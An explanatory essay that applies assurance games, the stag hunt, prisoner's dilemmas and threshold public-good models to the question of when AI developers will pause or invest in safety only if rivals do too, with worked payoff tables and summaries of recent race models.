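# Assurance Problems in AI Safety Investment: When Each Developer Will Contribute Only If Enough Others Do

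## What an assurance problem is

An assurance problem arises when each member of a group would contribute to something if it could count on the others to contribute too, but not otherwise. Suppose two companies that develop advanced AI systems are each deciding whether to adopt a burdensome safety measure that achieves nothing unless both adopt it. The simplest case is a delay. If one developer holds back its next model for three months and the other does not, the new capabilities arrive at about the time they would have arrived anyway. Neither developer can force the other to adopt the measure, and each has to choose before it knows what the other will do.

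Some numbers make the situation easier to reason about. Adopting the measure costs a developer 1. If both adopt it, each gets a benefit worth 4, which leaves each of them 3 ahead. A developer that adopts it alone pays the cost and gets nothing back, so it ends at −1. A developer that does not adopt it stays at 0 whatever the other does. The unit could be millions of dollars or anything else the developers care about, since only the proportions matter. If we call the costly measure a contribution, one developer's results look like this (the other developer faces the same table):

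| | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 3 | −1 |
| **Do not contribute** | 0 | 0 |

If both developers are contributing, one that stopped would see its payoff fall from 3 to 0, so neither wants to stop. If neither is contributing, one that started would see its payoff fall from 0 to −1, so neither wants to start. Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning that no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Both developers prefer the equilibrium where they contribute, but they can remain indefinitely in the one where neither does.

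Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party's best choice is to contribute if enough others do and not to contribute otherwise. Heckathorn (1996) explains the name by noting that a player needs only confidence that the other will cooperate in order to cooperate too. Fines and subsidies are unnecessary, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where not contributing is best for each party whatever the others do.

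Whether a developer should contribute depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other developer contributing. Contributing brings 3 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. Not contributing brings 0. The two options are equal when p is 25%, and contributing is better when p is higher. This threshold is the developer's critical belief, the lowest probability of the other contributing at which its own contribution is worth the cost. In this game, it equals the cost divided by the benefit.

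That is a fairly undemanding standard. A developer should contribute even if it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival won't. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a chapter published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, makes the general point that players can have enough reason to cooperate even when they are far from certain that others will. It also warns that the group can end in the worse equilibrium even if each player knows that the others would like everyone to cooperate, because knowing what someone wants is different from knowing what they will do. A developer can be quite sure that its rival would welcome a joint delay and still suspect that the rival will keep training because it is unsure what the developer will do.

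### The stag hunt and its descendants

The oldest version of the story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes early humans hunting a deer. Each hunter understood that he had to hold his position, but if a hare ran past, he would chase it without caring that his companions lost their deer as a result. These hunters had no foresight and did not plan even for the next day. Later theorists adapted the story into a game called the stag hunt, in which the hunters are no longer short-sighted. They know exactly what they stand to gain from the deer, but may still settle for hares because they doubt one another.

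In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to the story. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3, no matter what the other hunter does. Hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, and one who goes after it alone gets nothing. The structure is the same as in the two-developer example, but the critical belief is three quarters instead of one quarter, because the hunter gives up a safe 3 for a chance at 4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare should therefore hunt hare, while an AI developer who is equally unsure about the other developer should contribute, for an average gain of 1. Knowing that a situation is an assurance game therefore doesn't settle much about whether to contribute until somebody has estimated the costs and benefits.

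Skyrms also allows a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares. An AI developer might gain similarly by picking up customers from a rival that has slowed down. If that gain were worth 1 in the developers' game, the critical belief would rise from a quarter to a third, and if it were worth 2, to a half. Above 3, contributing would not be worthwhile even for a developer certain that the other would contribute, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

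David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, which Skyrms reads as another stag hunt, is closer to the developers' case than the hunt itself. If only one man rows, the boat goes nowhere and he has wasted his effort, while the man who sits still loses nothing. Hume also saw that agreement gets harder as the group grows. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each can easily tell what the other has in mind, but a thousand people could hardly manage it. For example, suppose ten developers face the payoffs in the table, the measure works only if all ten adopt it, and each decides independently. For there to be a 25% chance that the other nine all contribute, each of them has to be about 86% likely to do so.

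The term "assurance" entered the subject through economics. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, used two simple games to think about how much an economy should save and invest for the future. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains how they differ. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, a many-person prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting even when everybody else cooperates, so universal defection is the only equilibrium. In the assurance problem, each player prefers to cooperate if all the others do, and otherwise prefers to defect. This change in preferences adds a second equilibrium, in which everyone cooperates.

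Players in an isolation paradox who all promise to cooperate each have reason to break the promise, so they need someone to enforce it, whereas players in an assurance problem would keep the promise if they believed the others would. Hammond concludes that anyone who cares about the common good should want to turn isolation paradoxes into assurance problems. In Sen's version of the assurance problem, a single defector is enough to make cooperation a mistake for everyone else. This is no stricter than the modern definition when there are only two players, but it would be a very demanding condition for a dozen AI companies in several countries. The modern definition relaxes it by requiring only that "enough others" cooperate.

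C. Ford Runge (1984), in *Institutions and the Free Rider*, then used the distinction to criticize the tendency of political scientists and economists to model every shared benefit as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each person hopes to enjoy what others provide. Runge objected that this model explains how institutions break down but not why people build them. If each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, people have a reason to set up rules that establish what they can expect of one another. Once they share those expectations, contributing voluntarily can be the best choice for each of them. Runge's argument shows only that this is possible. Whether a particular free-rider problem is really an assurance problem depends on its payoffs, which have to be checked case by case.

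Much writing on AI safety has the habit that Runge complained of. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, attribute underinvestment in safety to "classic free-rider dynamics", because a company bears the cost of its own precautions and can benefit from everyone else's. That is surely right for some precautions. But in the two-developer example neither developer can free-ride, because a lone contribution benefits nobody. Mengesha (2026) warns of both free riding and coordination failure in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which discusses how companies and governments should prepare for AI accidents. Mengesha also notes that one actor's response may not work until another has responded.

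### Which safety measures are wasted alone

Whether an AI developer faces an assurance problem depends first on the measure. In the example, a developer that contributes alone gets no benefit. If it instead gets some benefit s, the critical belief falls to (1 − s)/(4 − s). When s is one half, a 14% chance that the other developer will contribute is enough. Once s reaches 1, that benefit makes up for what the developer gives up by contributing, so a sensible developer adopts the measure whatever it expects others to do.

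Slowing down capability work is the clearest candidate for a measure with a low s. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. On this account, a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause, which is worse than the wasted effort in the table.

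Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this, and I-will-if-you-will reasoning is convenient for any company that would rather not stop. The argument is still reasonable for a developer level with its rivals. It is weaker for a developer with a long lead, since a pause by the leader delays the most advanced systems by up to the length of that lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the risks serious and might have prompted others to act. A lone pause may therefore have some value as a signal even if it barely delays the most advanced systems.

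Limits on automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones, probably lose even more of their effectiveness when only one developer adopts them. The worry is that progress will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and one developer's restraint does little about that if another developer accelerates. The developer that held back would also fall further behind its rivals over time. One of the triggers in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings what used to take two. A developer that kept to the old pace while a rival reached the new one would fall behind by another year's worth of progress every year. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the pressure on each company not to slow this process unilaterally.

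Testing one's own model is different. A developer that looks for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour in its system learns about that system and can fix what it finds, whether or not its competitors test theirs. Its customers are safer, and it is less likely to cause an expensive accident. But if the tests turn up a problem that nobody can fix quickly, holding the model back is a delay, with the same weaknesses as any delay that competitors don't join. A company can therefore be willing to test and still hesitate to promise in advance what it will do about a bad result.

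Securing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, falls between the two. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Good security protects a developer's own model, but a thief who only wants a capable model can steal from whichever comparable developer has the weakest security. Cost also matters. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic continues to commit unilaterally to the protections it already has, but it includes RAND Security Level 4, a standard strong enough to stop state-level attackers, only in its recommendations for the whole industry. In the example, suppose the stronger standard costs 3 instead of 1 and is worth 1 to a developer that adopts it alone. The critical belief is then two thirds, so a developer would still want to be fairly sure that the others will adopt the standard before paying for it.

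Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for everyone. The first group includes systematic assessments of its models' behaviour and published reports on their risks. For the second, the company has made some commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in an assurance game would offer to contribute on these terms, but a company that expected never to have to honour them might offer the same terms, so an outsider cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of company Anthropic is.

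Much therefore depends on whether the payoffs in the table resemble those AI developers face, or whether a developer would gain most by racing ahead while the others held back. If the payoffs are similar, would publishing how many developers comply give each of them enough confidence to join? And where does the model fail, given the assumption that everyone knows what the measure is worth, how many developers it needs, and what counts as adopting it?

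## Is the AI safety race an assurance game?

Which game a pair of AI developers is playing depends largely on whether a developer would rather race or hold back if its rival holds back, and which it would rather do if its rival races. The game could be an assurance game, a prisoner's dilemma, or one of three others, and people who argue about "the AI race" sometimes have one of those three in mind without saying so.

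| Game | One developer's outcomes, best to worst | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | both hold back, or both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Deadlock | race alone; both race; both hold back; hold back alone | both race, and neither would want a deal |
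| Chicken | race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | one races and the other gives way |
| Harmony | both hold back; hold back alone; race alone; both race | both hold back |

Some of these orders can vary slightly without changing the type of game. The earlier two-developer example was still an assurance game even though racing alone and racing together tied at 0. Harmony covers any order in which holding back is best whatever the rival does.

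In a game of chicken, the developer that seems more reckless has an advantage, because its rival then does better by giving way. In a deadlock, the developers have nothing to negotiate, because each would rather they both race than both hold back.

### How much risk it takes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, derives the game from a few payoffs and probabilities. Two sides can each build a superintelligent AI system or refrain. If neither builds one, each gets 0. If one side builds one first and keeps control of it, that side gains W and the other loses W. But the winner loses control with probability q, causing a catastrophe in which each side loses D. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

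If one side races while its rival holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. If it also holds back, its payoff is 0. It therefore does better by holding back when qD > (1 − q)W, or equivalently when q > W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Setting W at 1 and D at 9 gives these results for one side on either side of the boundary:

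| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **Race alone** | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Both race** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **Hold back alone** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the probability of doom is 5%, racing alone is the best outcome, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game. The essay replies to commentators who think agreement is hopeless, including one who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well over 50%. With these payoffs, that would be true only if the loss from a catastrophe were no larger than the gain from winning.

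Restraint can still be difficult past the boundary. The critical belief in this game is (1 − q)W/(qD). When q is 20%, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will. When q is 11%, it would have to be 90% sure. If everyone accepts a risk slightly above the boundary, the game is technically an assurance game, but almost any doubt about the other side would start the race.

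The essay correctly points out that the boundary doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because nobody can lose to a rival that isn't racing. Fear of losing does raise the critical belief, however. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the critical belief at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%. American fears of Chinese dominance (or the reverse) can't turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but they can make each side demand much stronger evidence before it stops.

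Small changes to the assumptions produce the other games. If losing carries no penalty, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever q is below about 5%, so the game is a deadlock. The essay also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both systems can, each with an independent 20% chance, a joint race ends in catastrophe 36% of the time and is worth −3.24 to each side. This is worse than the −2.6 from holding back alone, so the game becomes harmony. The game becomes chicken if a lone racer is fairly safe but two racers cut corners, for instance if the risk is 5% with one racer and 20% with two.

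The boundary also moves if restraint means slowing development rather than stopping it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, analyses this case. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the work that humans do with their minds. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either imposes a shared cost on both. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Before the shared cost, accelerating then gains the country 30% of the difference between 10 and 4, or 1.8. If the shared cost is below 1.8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is higher, they are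 in an assurance game.

The first formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, was gloomier. In it, teams trade safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster and that when one team cuts safety, its competitors are encouraged to do the same. Oddly, teams in the model could be in more danger if they knew more about one another's progress. One objection in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, is that each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real laboratory might invest far more in safety once its leaders thought their current work was dangerous. The 2016 model also assumed that the harm from a disaster couldn't exceed the value of winning. In the later essay's terms, that would put the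 boundary at 50% or higher.

### When the rival races anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025) seems to contradict all this, concluding that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. It compares a leader, who deploys AGI first, with a follower, who doesn't. In a winner-takes-all race for a prize worth V, with deployment costing I, the leader's expected payoff is (1 − q)V − qD − I, where q is the probability that the leader loses control and D is the damage from the resulting catastrophe. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same damage if the leader loses control, so its expected payoff is −qD. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels qD and leaves (1 − q)V − I, so leading beats following whenever V is greater than I/(1 − q).

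With a 20% risk again, D at 9 and a deployment cost of 0.1, each party would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 0.125. But deployment has a negative expected payoff until the prize reaches about 2.4. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a prize of 1, for example, the leader expects to lose 1.1 but deploys anyway because the follower expects to lose 1.8. Raising D widens the region.

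The same cancellation occurs in the essay's game. In the 20% column of the table above, a side whose rival is racing gets −1.8 if it races too and −2.6 if it doesn't. The difference is 0.8, which is (1 − q)W and doesn't depend on D. If the rival races, both sides bear the shared risk whether or not this side races too, so the risk is a reason to stop only if nobody would then be racing.

Tan's comparison leaves that alternative out, since a follower by definition has a rival who has already deployed. Tan acknowledges this, saying that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while the preemption model assumes by default that the opponent is accelerating. Both results can therefore hold. The preemption model explains why developers who are already racing might continue despite a risk that frightens them, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to stop together. The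 cancellation doesn't fully support Tan's doubts about voluntary pause agreements, because a credible agreement would change what each side expects the other to do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds similar behaviour in a model of competing firms. The model assumes that being first to AGI is extremely valuable and that unsafe development might end in catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

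There is also a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the research for general readers, Dziuda explains that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they had taken part in the race, so they may as well try to win.

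Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Proposals to restrict computing power might therefore reduce risk when many firms compete but increase it when few do.

In the Chicago model, firms adjust their spending by degrees rather than choosing between racing and stopping, so it isn't simply an assurance game. But it shares the feature that matters most for cooperation, which is that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, competitors would take advantage of that firm's caution.

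### Races in which developers can react

Real developers can watch one another and change pace, but a model with a single simultaneous choice leaves this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that set their speed continuously while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is beyond the level that current safety can handle. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

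The model has three cases, depending on the level of risk. If the risk is low enough, firms cannot sustain restraint, because each gains by racing whatever its rival does. At intermediate levels, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. At higher levels, pacing remains an equilibrium but permanent racing does not. The cutoffs depend on how fast safety improves and how strongly profits respond to progress. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

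In one example of the intermediate case, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.4 per unit of current profit if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until a rival that never slows has caught up, the leader earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a firm racing if it is sure that its rival will race.

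This model differs from Tan's in the high-risk case. The leading firm's system is the one that has advanced faster than safety, so the firm can remove the danger for a while by slowing down. The shared risk therefore no longer cancels out completely, and if it is large enough, the leader does better by slowing for a time, even if its rival never does. Stopping alone is pointless only for a developer whose rival would reach the dangerous level at about the same time.

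Pacing is also more fragile when firms can hide internal progress until they deploy a model, because a firm could then abandon pacing and build a lead before its rival noticed. At intermediate risk levels, if the maximum possible risk is also moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay before a rival notices is short.

### Whose catastrophe, and whose estimate

All these results depend on how much of the catastrophe's harm the decision-makers expect to bear. A company that would double its value by winning, and can lose at most its current value, has a D no larger than its W. With the essay's payoffs, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk passed 50%. Its chief executive might use a much larger D, because they could lose their life and family as well as the company. But one commenter on the essay notes that a leader who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing has a personal reason to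 hurry, which raises W.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can be an equilibrium even if a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Ordinary accidents are different again, because the seller of the product often bears the damage. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition generally makes businesses using AI models invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The company supplying the model may invest too little, since it doesn't capture all the benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the finding is no guide to a race in which every party suffers the same disaster.

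Developers also have to agree roughly on q. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites estimates of 10 to 20% from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If D is nine times W, a developer at the bottom of Amodei's range would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too, while one at the top would need only 33% confidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is not zero, and Hassabis added that it is probably not negligible, so their statements are compatible with either game.

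Overall estimates of doom can also overstate q, the extra risk from racing compared with mutual restraint, because they may include dangers that a pause wouldn't remove. Someone who puts the total risk at 20% but thinks a pause would only reduce it to 15% has a q of about 5%.

A more awkward disagreement arises when each developer thinks it is the safer one. Tan calls the resulting incentive the "saviour premium", which is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the risk a developer sees in its rival's system and the risk it sees in its own. Suppose each developer puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 25%. The average is still 20%, but in the essay's game the critical belief rises from 44% to 71%. Concern about catastrophe now pushes both developers towards racing, and the premium grows with that concern. Several AI companies justify their work in roughly these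 terms, so this may be a more serious obstacle than ordinary greed.

### When one developer would race regardless

The developers don't all have to be playing the same game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries of unequal ability that can each race or pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pause makes its system safe at the cost of some speed. Suppose the catastrophe costs twice what a safe win is worth, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty about the technology is low. Their formulas then give different results depending on how far ahead the leader is:

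| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Leader's best choice | Laggard's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (no lead)** | match the rival | match the rival | both pause, or both race |
| **73%** | match the rival | race | both race |
| **88%** | pause | race | leader pauses, laggard races |

In the middle row, the leader faces an assurance game and the laggard a prisoner's dilemma. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it knows the laggard will race, so it races too. The laggard's payoffs alone rule out the equilibrium in which both pause, and reassurance from the leader can't restore it. With a bigger lead, the leader is safe enough from being overtaken that it pauses even if the laggard races.

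Sharing the prize can reduce the laggard's incentive to race. If losing safely were worth 30% of winning instead of nothing, the laggard in the middle row would no longer gain by racing against a leader that paused, and both countries would be back in an assurance game. Tan's model requires a much larger share because the rival is about to deploy. With the numbers used earlier, the follower would need about 49% of the prize for competition to stop causing premature deployment. A smaller reward for winning might therefore persuade developers to join a pause that others are keeping, but slowing a race in its last stages would require a nearly equal split.

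Developers can also be unsure whether a rival would pause if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Both answers fit an assurance game, though neither committed the speaker to pausing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when each of two firms would stop if the other did, but suspects that the other might be a type that never stops.

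If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop. With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever. Firms that are willing to stop may therefore keep racing because each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. With more than two developers, the harm from a real or suspected holdout also depends on whether restraint by the others still achieves anything without it.

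## Safety benefits that appear only above a threshold

A holdout does less damage when a safety measure can work without it. Suppose six companies develop advanced AI, and a joint delay achieves its purpose if any four take part, because the other two could not get far ahead in that time. Four willing companies can then delay without the others. But the two that stay out become just as safe without delaying their own work, so each of the six would rather be one of those two.

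A benefit like this is a threshold public good. It appears only when contributions reach the threshold, which is four here, and everyone then receives it, including parties that contributed nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) set out the standard model in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Members of a group simultaneously choose whether to make a fixed contribution or none. In the basic version, contributors get no refund if the group falls short.

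A party is pivotal if its contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. With a threshold of four, a developer is pivotal when exactly three others contribute. If fewer do, its contribution is wasted, and if more do, the group reaches the threshold without it. In the two-developer example, a contributor was pivotal whenever the other developer contributed, so no contribution was unnecessary.

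### Three versions with six developers

This example uses the earlier payoffs, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, and assumes that five of the six developers each contribute independently with probability p. Whether the sixth should contribute depends on how many contributors the measure needs and on who gets the benefit.

In version (a), the measure needs four contributors and only contributors benefit. A safety certificate could work like this if customers began to look for it once four companies had one. (Economists call such a benefit a club good, because its suppliers can keep outsiders from enjoying it.) A developer that contributes gets the 4 if at least three of the other five contribute too, and the probability of that is

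10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five of the others contribute. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible sets of three and four contributors. Contributing is worthwhile if four times the sum of these terms is at least 1, so the sum has to reach 25%. At p = 0.36 the terms are about 0.191, 0.054 and 0.006, which add up to 0.251, so the critical belief is about 0.36.

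In version (b), the measure again needs four contributors, but everyone benefits. If four or five of the others contribute, a developer gets the 4 whatever it does, so the second and third terms drop out. Only the chance of being pivotal is left, and contributing pays if

4 × 10p³(1 − p)² ≥ 1.

The chance of being pivotal reaches 25% when p is about 0.42, peaks at 34.6% when p is 0.6, and drops below 25% again when p passes about 0.76. So contributing is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.42 and 0.76. Below this range, too few others are likely to contribute, and above it, the others will probably reach the threshold without help.

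In version (c), the measure needs all six developers. A contributor is pivotal only if all five others contribute, so contributing pays if 4p⁵ ≥ 1. That requires p to be at least the fifth root of one quarter, or about 0.76. (It is a coincidence that the range in version (b) ends at almost the same number.)

The next table shows how much better off a developer expects to be if it contributes than if it doesn't.

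| Chance that each other developer contributes | (a) Four needed, contributors benefit | (b) Four needed, everyone benefits | (c) All six needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.99 |
| **50%** | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| **70%** | 2.35 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| **90%** | 2.97 | −0.71 | 1.36 |

The 50% row is easy to check by counting. Each of the five other developers either contributes or doesn't, which makes 32 equally likely combinations. At least three contribute in 16 of them, exactly three in 10, and all five in one. Multiplying 16/32, 10/32 and 1/32 by 4 and subtracting the cost of 1 gives the three results.

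Version (b) is an assurance problem below the threshold and a free-rider problem above it. Learning that the other developers are more likely to contribute can therefore lead a developer either to start contributing or to stop. For example, a developer that thinks each of the others is 30% likely to contribute should join if it learns that the figure is nearer 60%, but drop out if it later learns that the figure is 90%.

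Even at its strongest, the incentive to contribute is also weak. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) show in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that the chance of being pivotal is highest when p equals the share of the other parties whose contributions the group needs, which is three out of five here. At that value of p, contributing gains a developer only 0.38 on average, although the benefit is four times the cost. If the cost rose from 1 to 1.4, no value of p would make contributing worthwhile.

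These results assume that the other developers decide independently. *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm* (Rapoport 1985) works out the best choice in this kind of game under three different assumptions about what each person expects of the others. Such assumptions can reverse whether a developer should contribute. Suppose the other five will all follow the same government's lead, with equal chances that all of them contribute and that none do. A developer in version (b) is then never pivotal, so it should not contribute. In version (c) it is pivotal half the time, and contributing gains it 1 on average, whereas it would lose 0.88 if the others decided independently. When a measure needs every developer, those that tend to act together are therefore much better placed than those that decide independently.

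### Which four?

In version (b), the equilibria in which nobody randomises have either no contributors or exactly four. With four contributing, each contributor gets 3 and would fall to 0 by leaving, while each outsider gets 4 and would fall to 3 by joining. Having five contributors is not an equilibrium, because any of them could go from 3 to 4 by leaving. There are 15 ways to choose four developers out of six, so there are 16 such equilibria. Versions (a) and (c) each have only two, one with no contributors and one with all six.

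Dufwenberg and Patel (2014), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with an email from a manager who needs exactly two members of staff to serve as union representatives. All the staff want representation, but volunteering is pointless if nobody else will do it or if two others already have. The group has to avoid the equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and settle on one of the many in which somebody does.

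The second task gives the developers conflicting interests, which the two-developer assurance game does not. All six prefer any of the 15 successful equilibria to failure, but each most prefers the five in which it doesn't contribute. Once three have committed, the remaining three are in something like a game of chicken, since each would contribute if it had to but would rather one of the others did. Ledyard's survey of the experiments, *Public Goods* (1993), describes threshold games in general as chicken. That fits Ledyard's example, in which only one of two players needs to contribute, but if both had to, they would be in an assurance game.

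Dufwenberg and Patel added to the model people who like to return kindness, and the equilibria stayed the same. If nobody else is contributing, a lone contributor can't help anyone, so it has shown no kindness for others to return. Goodwill can rule out the outcome in which nobody contributes when surplus contributors also share the cost. For example, if a group of three needs two contributors, and two of the three care strongly about returning each other's favours, the only stable outcome may be that those two contribute. But costs are easier to share for a jointly funded testing laboratory than for a delay, since a fifth company that delays doesn't shorten the delay of the other four.

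If nothing identifies which four developers should contribute, each may contribute with the same probability, p. This is an equilibrium only if each developer is indifferent between contributing and not, which in version (b) means that p is either 0.42 or 0.76. The lower value is unstable because contributing becomes the better choice if p rises slightly, and not contributing does if p falls slightly. At 0.76, the group reaches the threshold about 85% of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is about 2.6, compared with an average of 3.3 if exactly four always contributed. The payoff is lower because the developers don't know which four should contribute, so some attempts fail and others include unnecessary contributions.

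Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the threshold stays the same while the group gets larger, the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike becomes less rewarding and less likely to succeed. With a threshold of four and the same payoffs, the chance of success falls from 85% for six developers to about 42% for sixteen. With seventeen or more, the only such equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes. New entrants can therefore cause a safety measure to fail even though it doesn't need their contributions, because each company has more others to leave the work to.

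This is probably too pessimistic about AI companies, which are not interchangeable and know one another well. Nöldeke and Peña point out that their assumption fails when group members interact repeatedly and can react to what happened before. If everyone expects the four largest companies to contribute, those four have reason to do so no matter how many small companies there are.

### Weakest links and best shots

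In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer named the two ends of this scale "weakest-link" and "best-shot" goods. The amount of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. For example, if several landowners each build a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. The amount of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, so the other contributions add nothing. If each party can only contribute or not, the threshold is the whole group for a weakest-link good and one party for a best-shot good.

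Version (c) is therefore both a weakest-link game and an assurance problem in Sen's strict sense. Nobody can free-ride, so the only difficulty is the required confidence that others will contribute, which rises from 0.36 in version (a) to 0.76.

For a best-shot good with the same payoffs, a developer is pivotal only if none of the other five contributes. Contributing is worthwhile if 4(1 − p)⁵ ≥ 1, which holds when p is below about 0.24. Because one contribution is enough, a developer doesn't need others to join it, but each may leave the job to someone else. If all six contribute with probability 0.24, there is a 19% chance that nobody does, even though any one of them could have supplied the benefit alone for a net gain of 3.

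Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work along these lines. They suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link case, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They suggest breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or in making systems more robust as best-shot cases, because others could adopt a breakthrough once somebody had made it. They also describe a middle category of aggregate efforts, such as developing shared standards for safety assessments, where success depends on the combined work of many contributors.

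Calling a problem weakest-link sets the threshold at every developer in the world. That may be right for a danger that any one careless developer could cause. But a company that is years behind the leaders hardly matters to a delay in frontier development, and treating its consent as essential would turn a version (b) problem into a much more demanding version (c) problem. Setting the threshold too low is also a problem, because four companies may then accept a delay that the fifth can defeat.

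### Fear and greed in the laboratory

Someone facing version (b) has two selfish reasons not to contribute. One is the fear that the group will fall short and the contribution will be wasted. The other, which experimenters usually call greed, is the hope of enjoying the benefit at the others' expense. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tried to separate these motives in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*.

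In the basic game, as Ledyard describes it, each of seven people had $5 and could contribute all of it or none. If enough of them contributed, everybody received $10, so contributors ended with $10 and the rest with $15. When the group needed three contributors, 51% of people contributed, and when it needed five, 64% did. If people chose independently at these rates, the increase would not make up for the higher threshold, because groups needing three contributors would succeed about 79% of the time and groups needing five about 51%.

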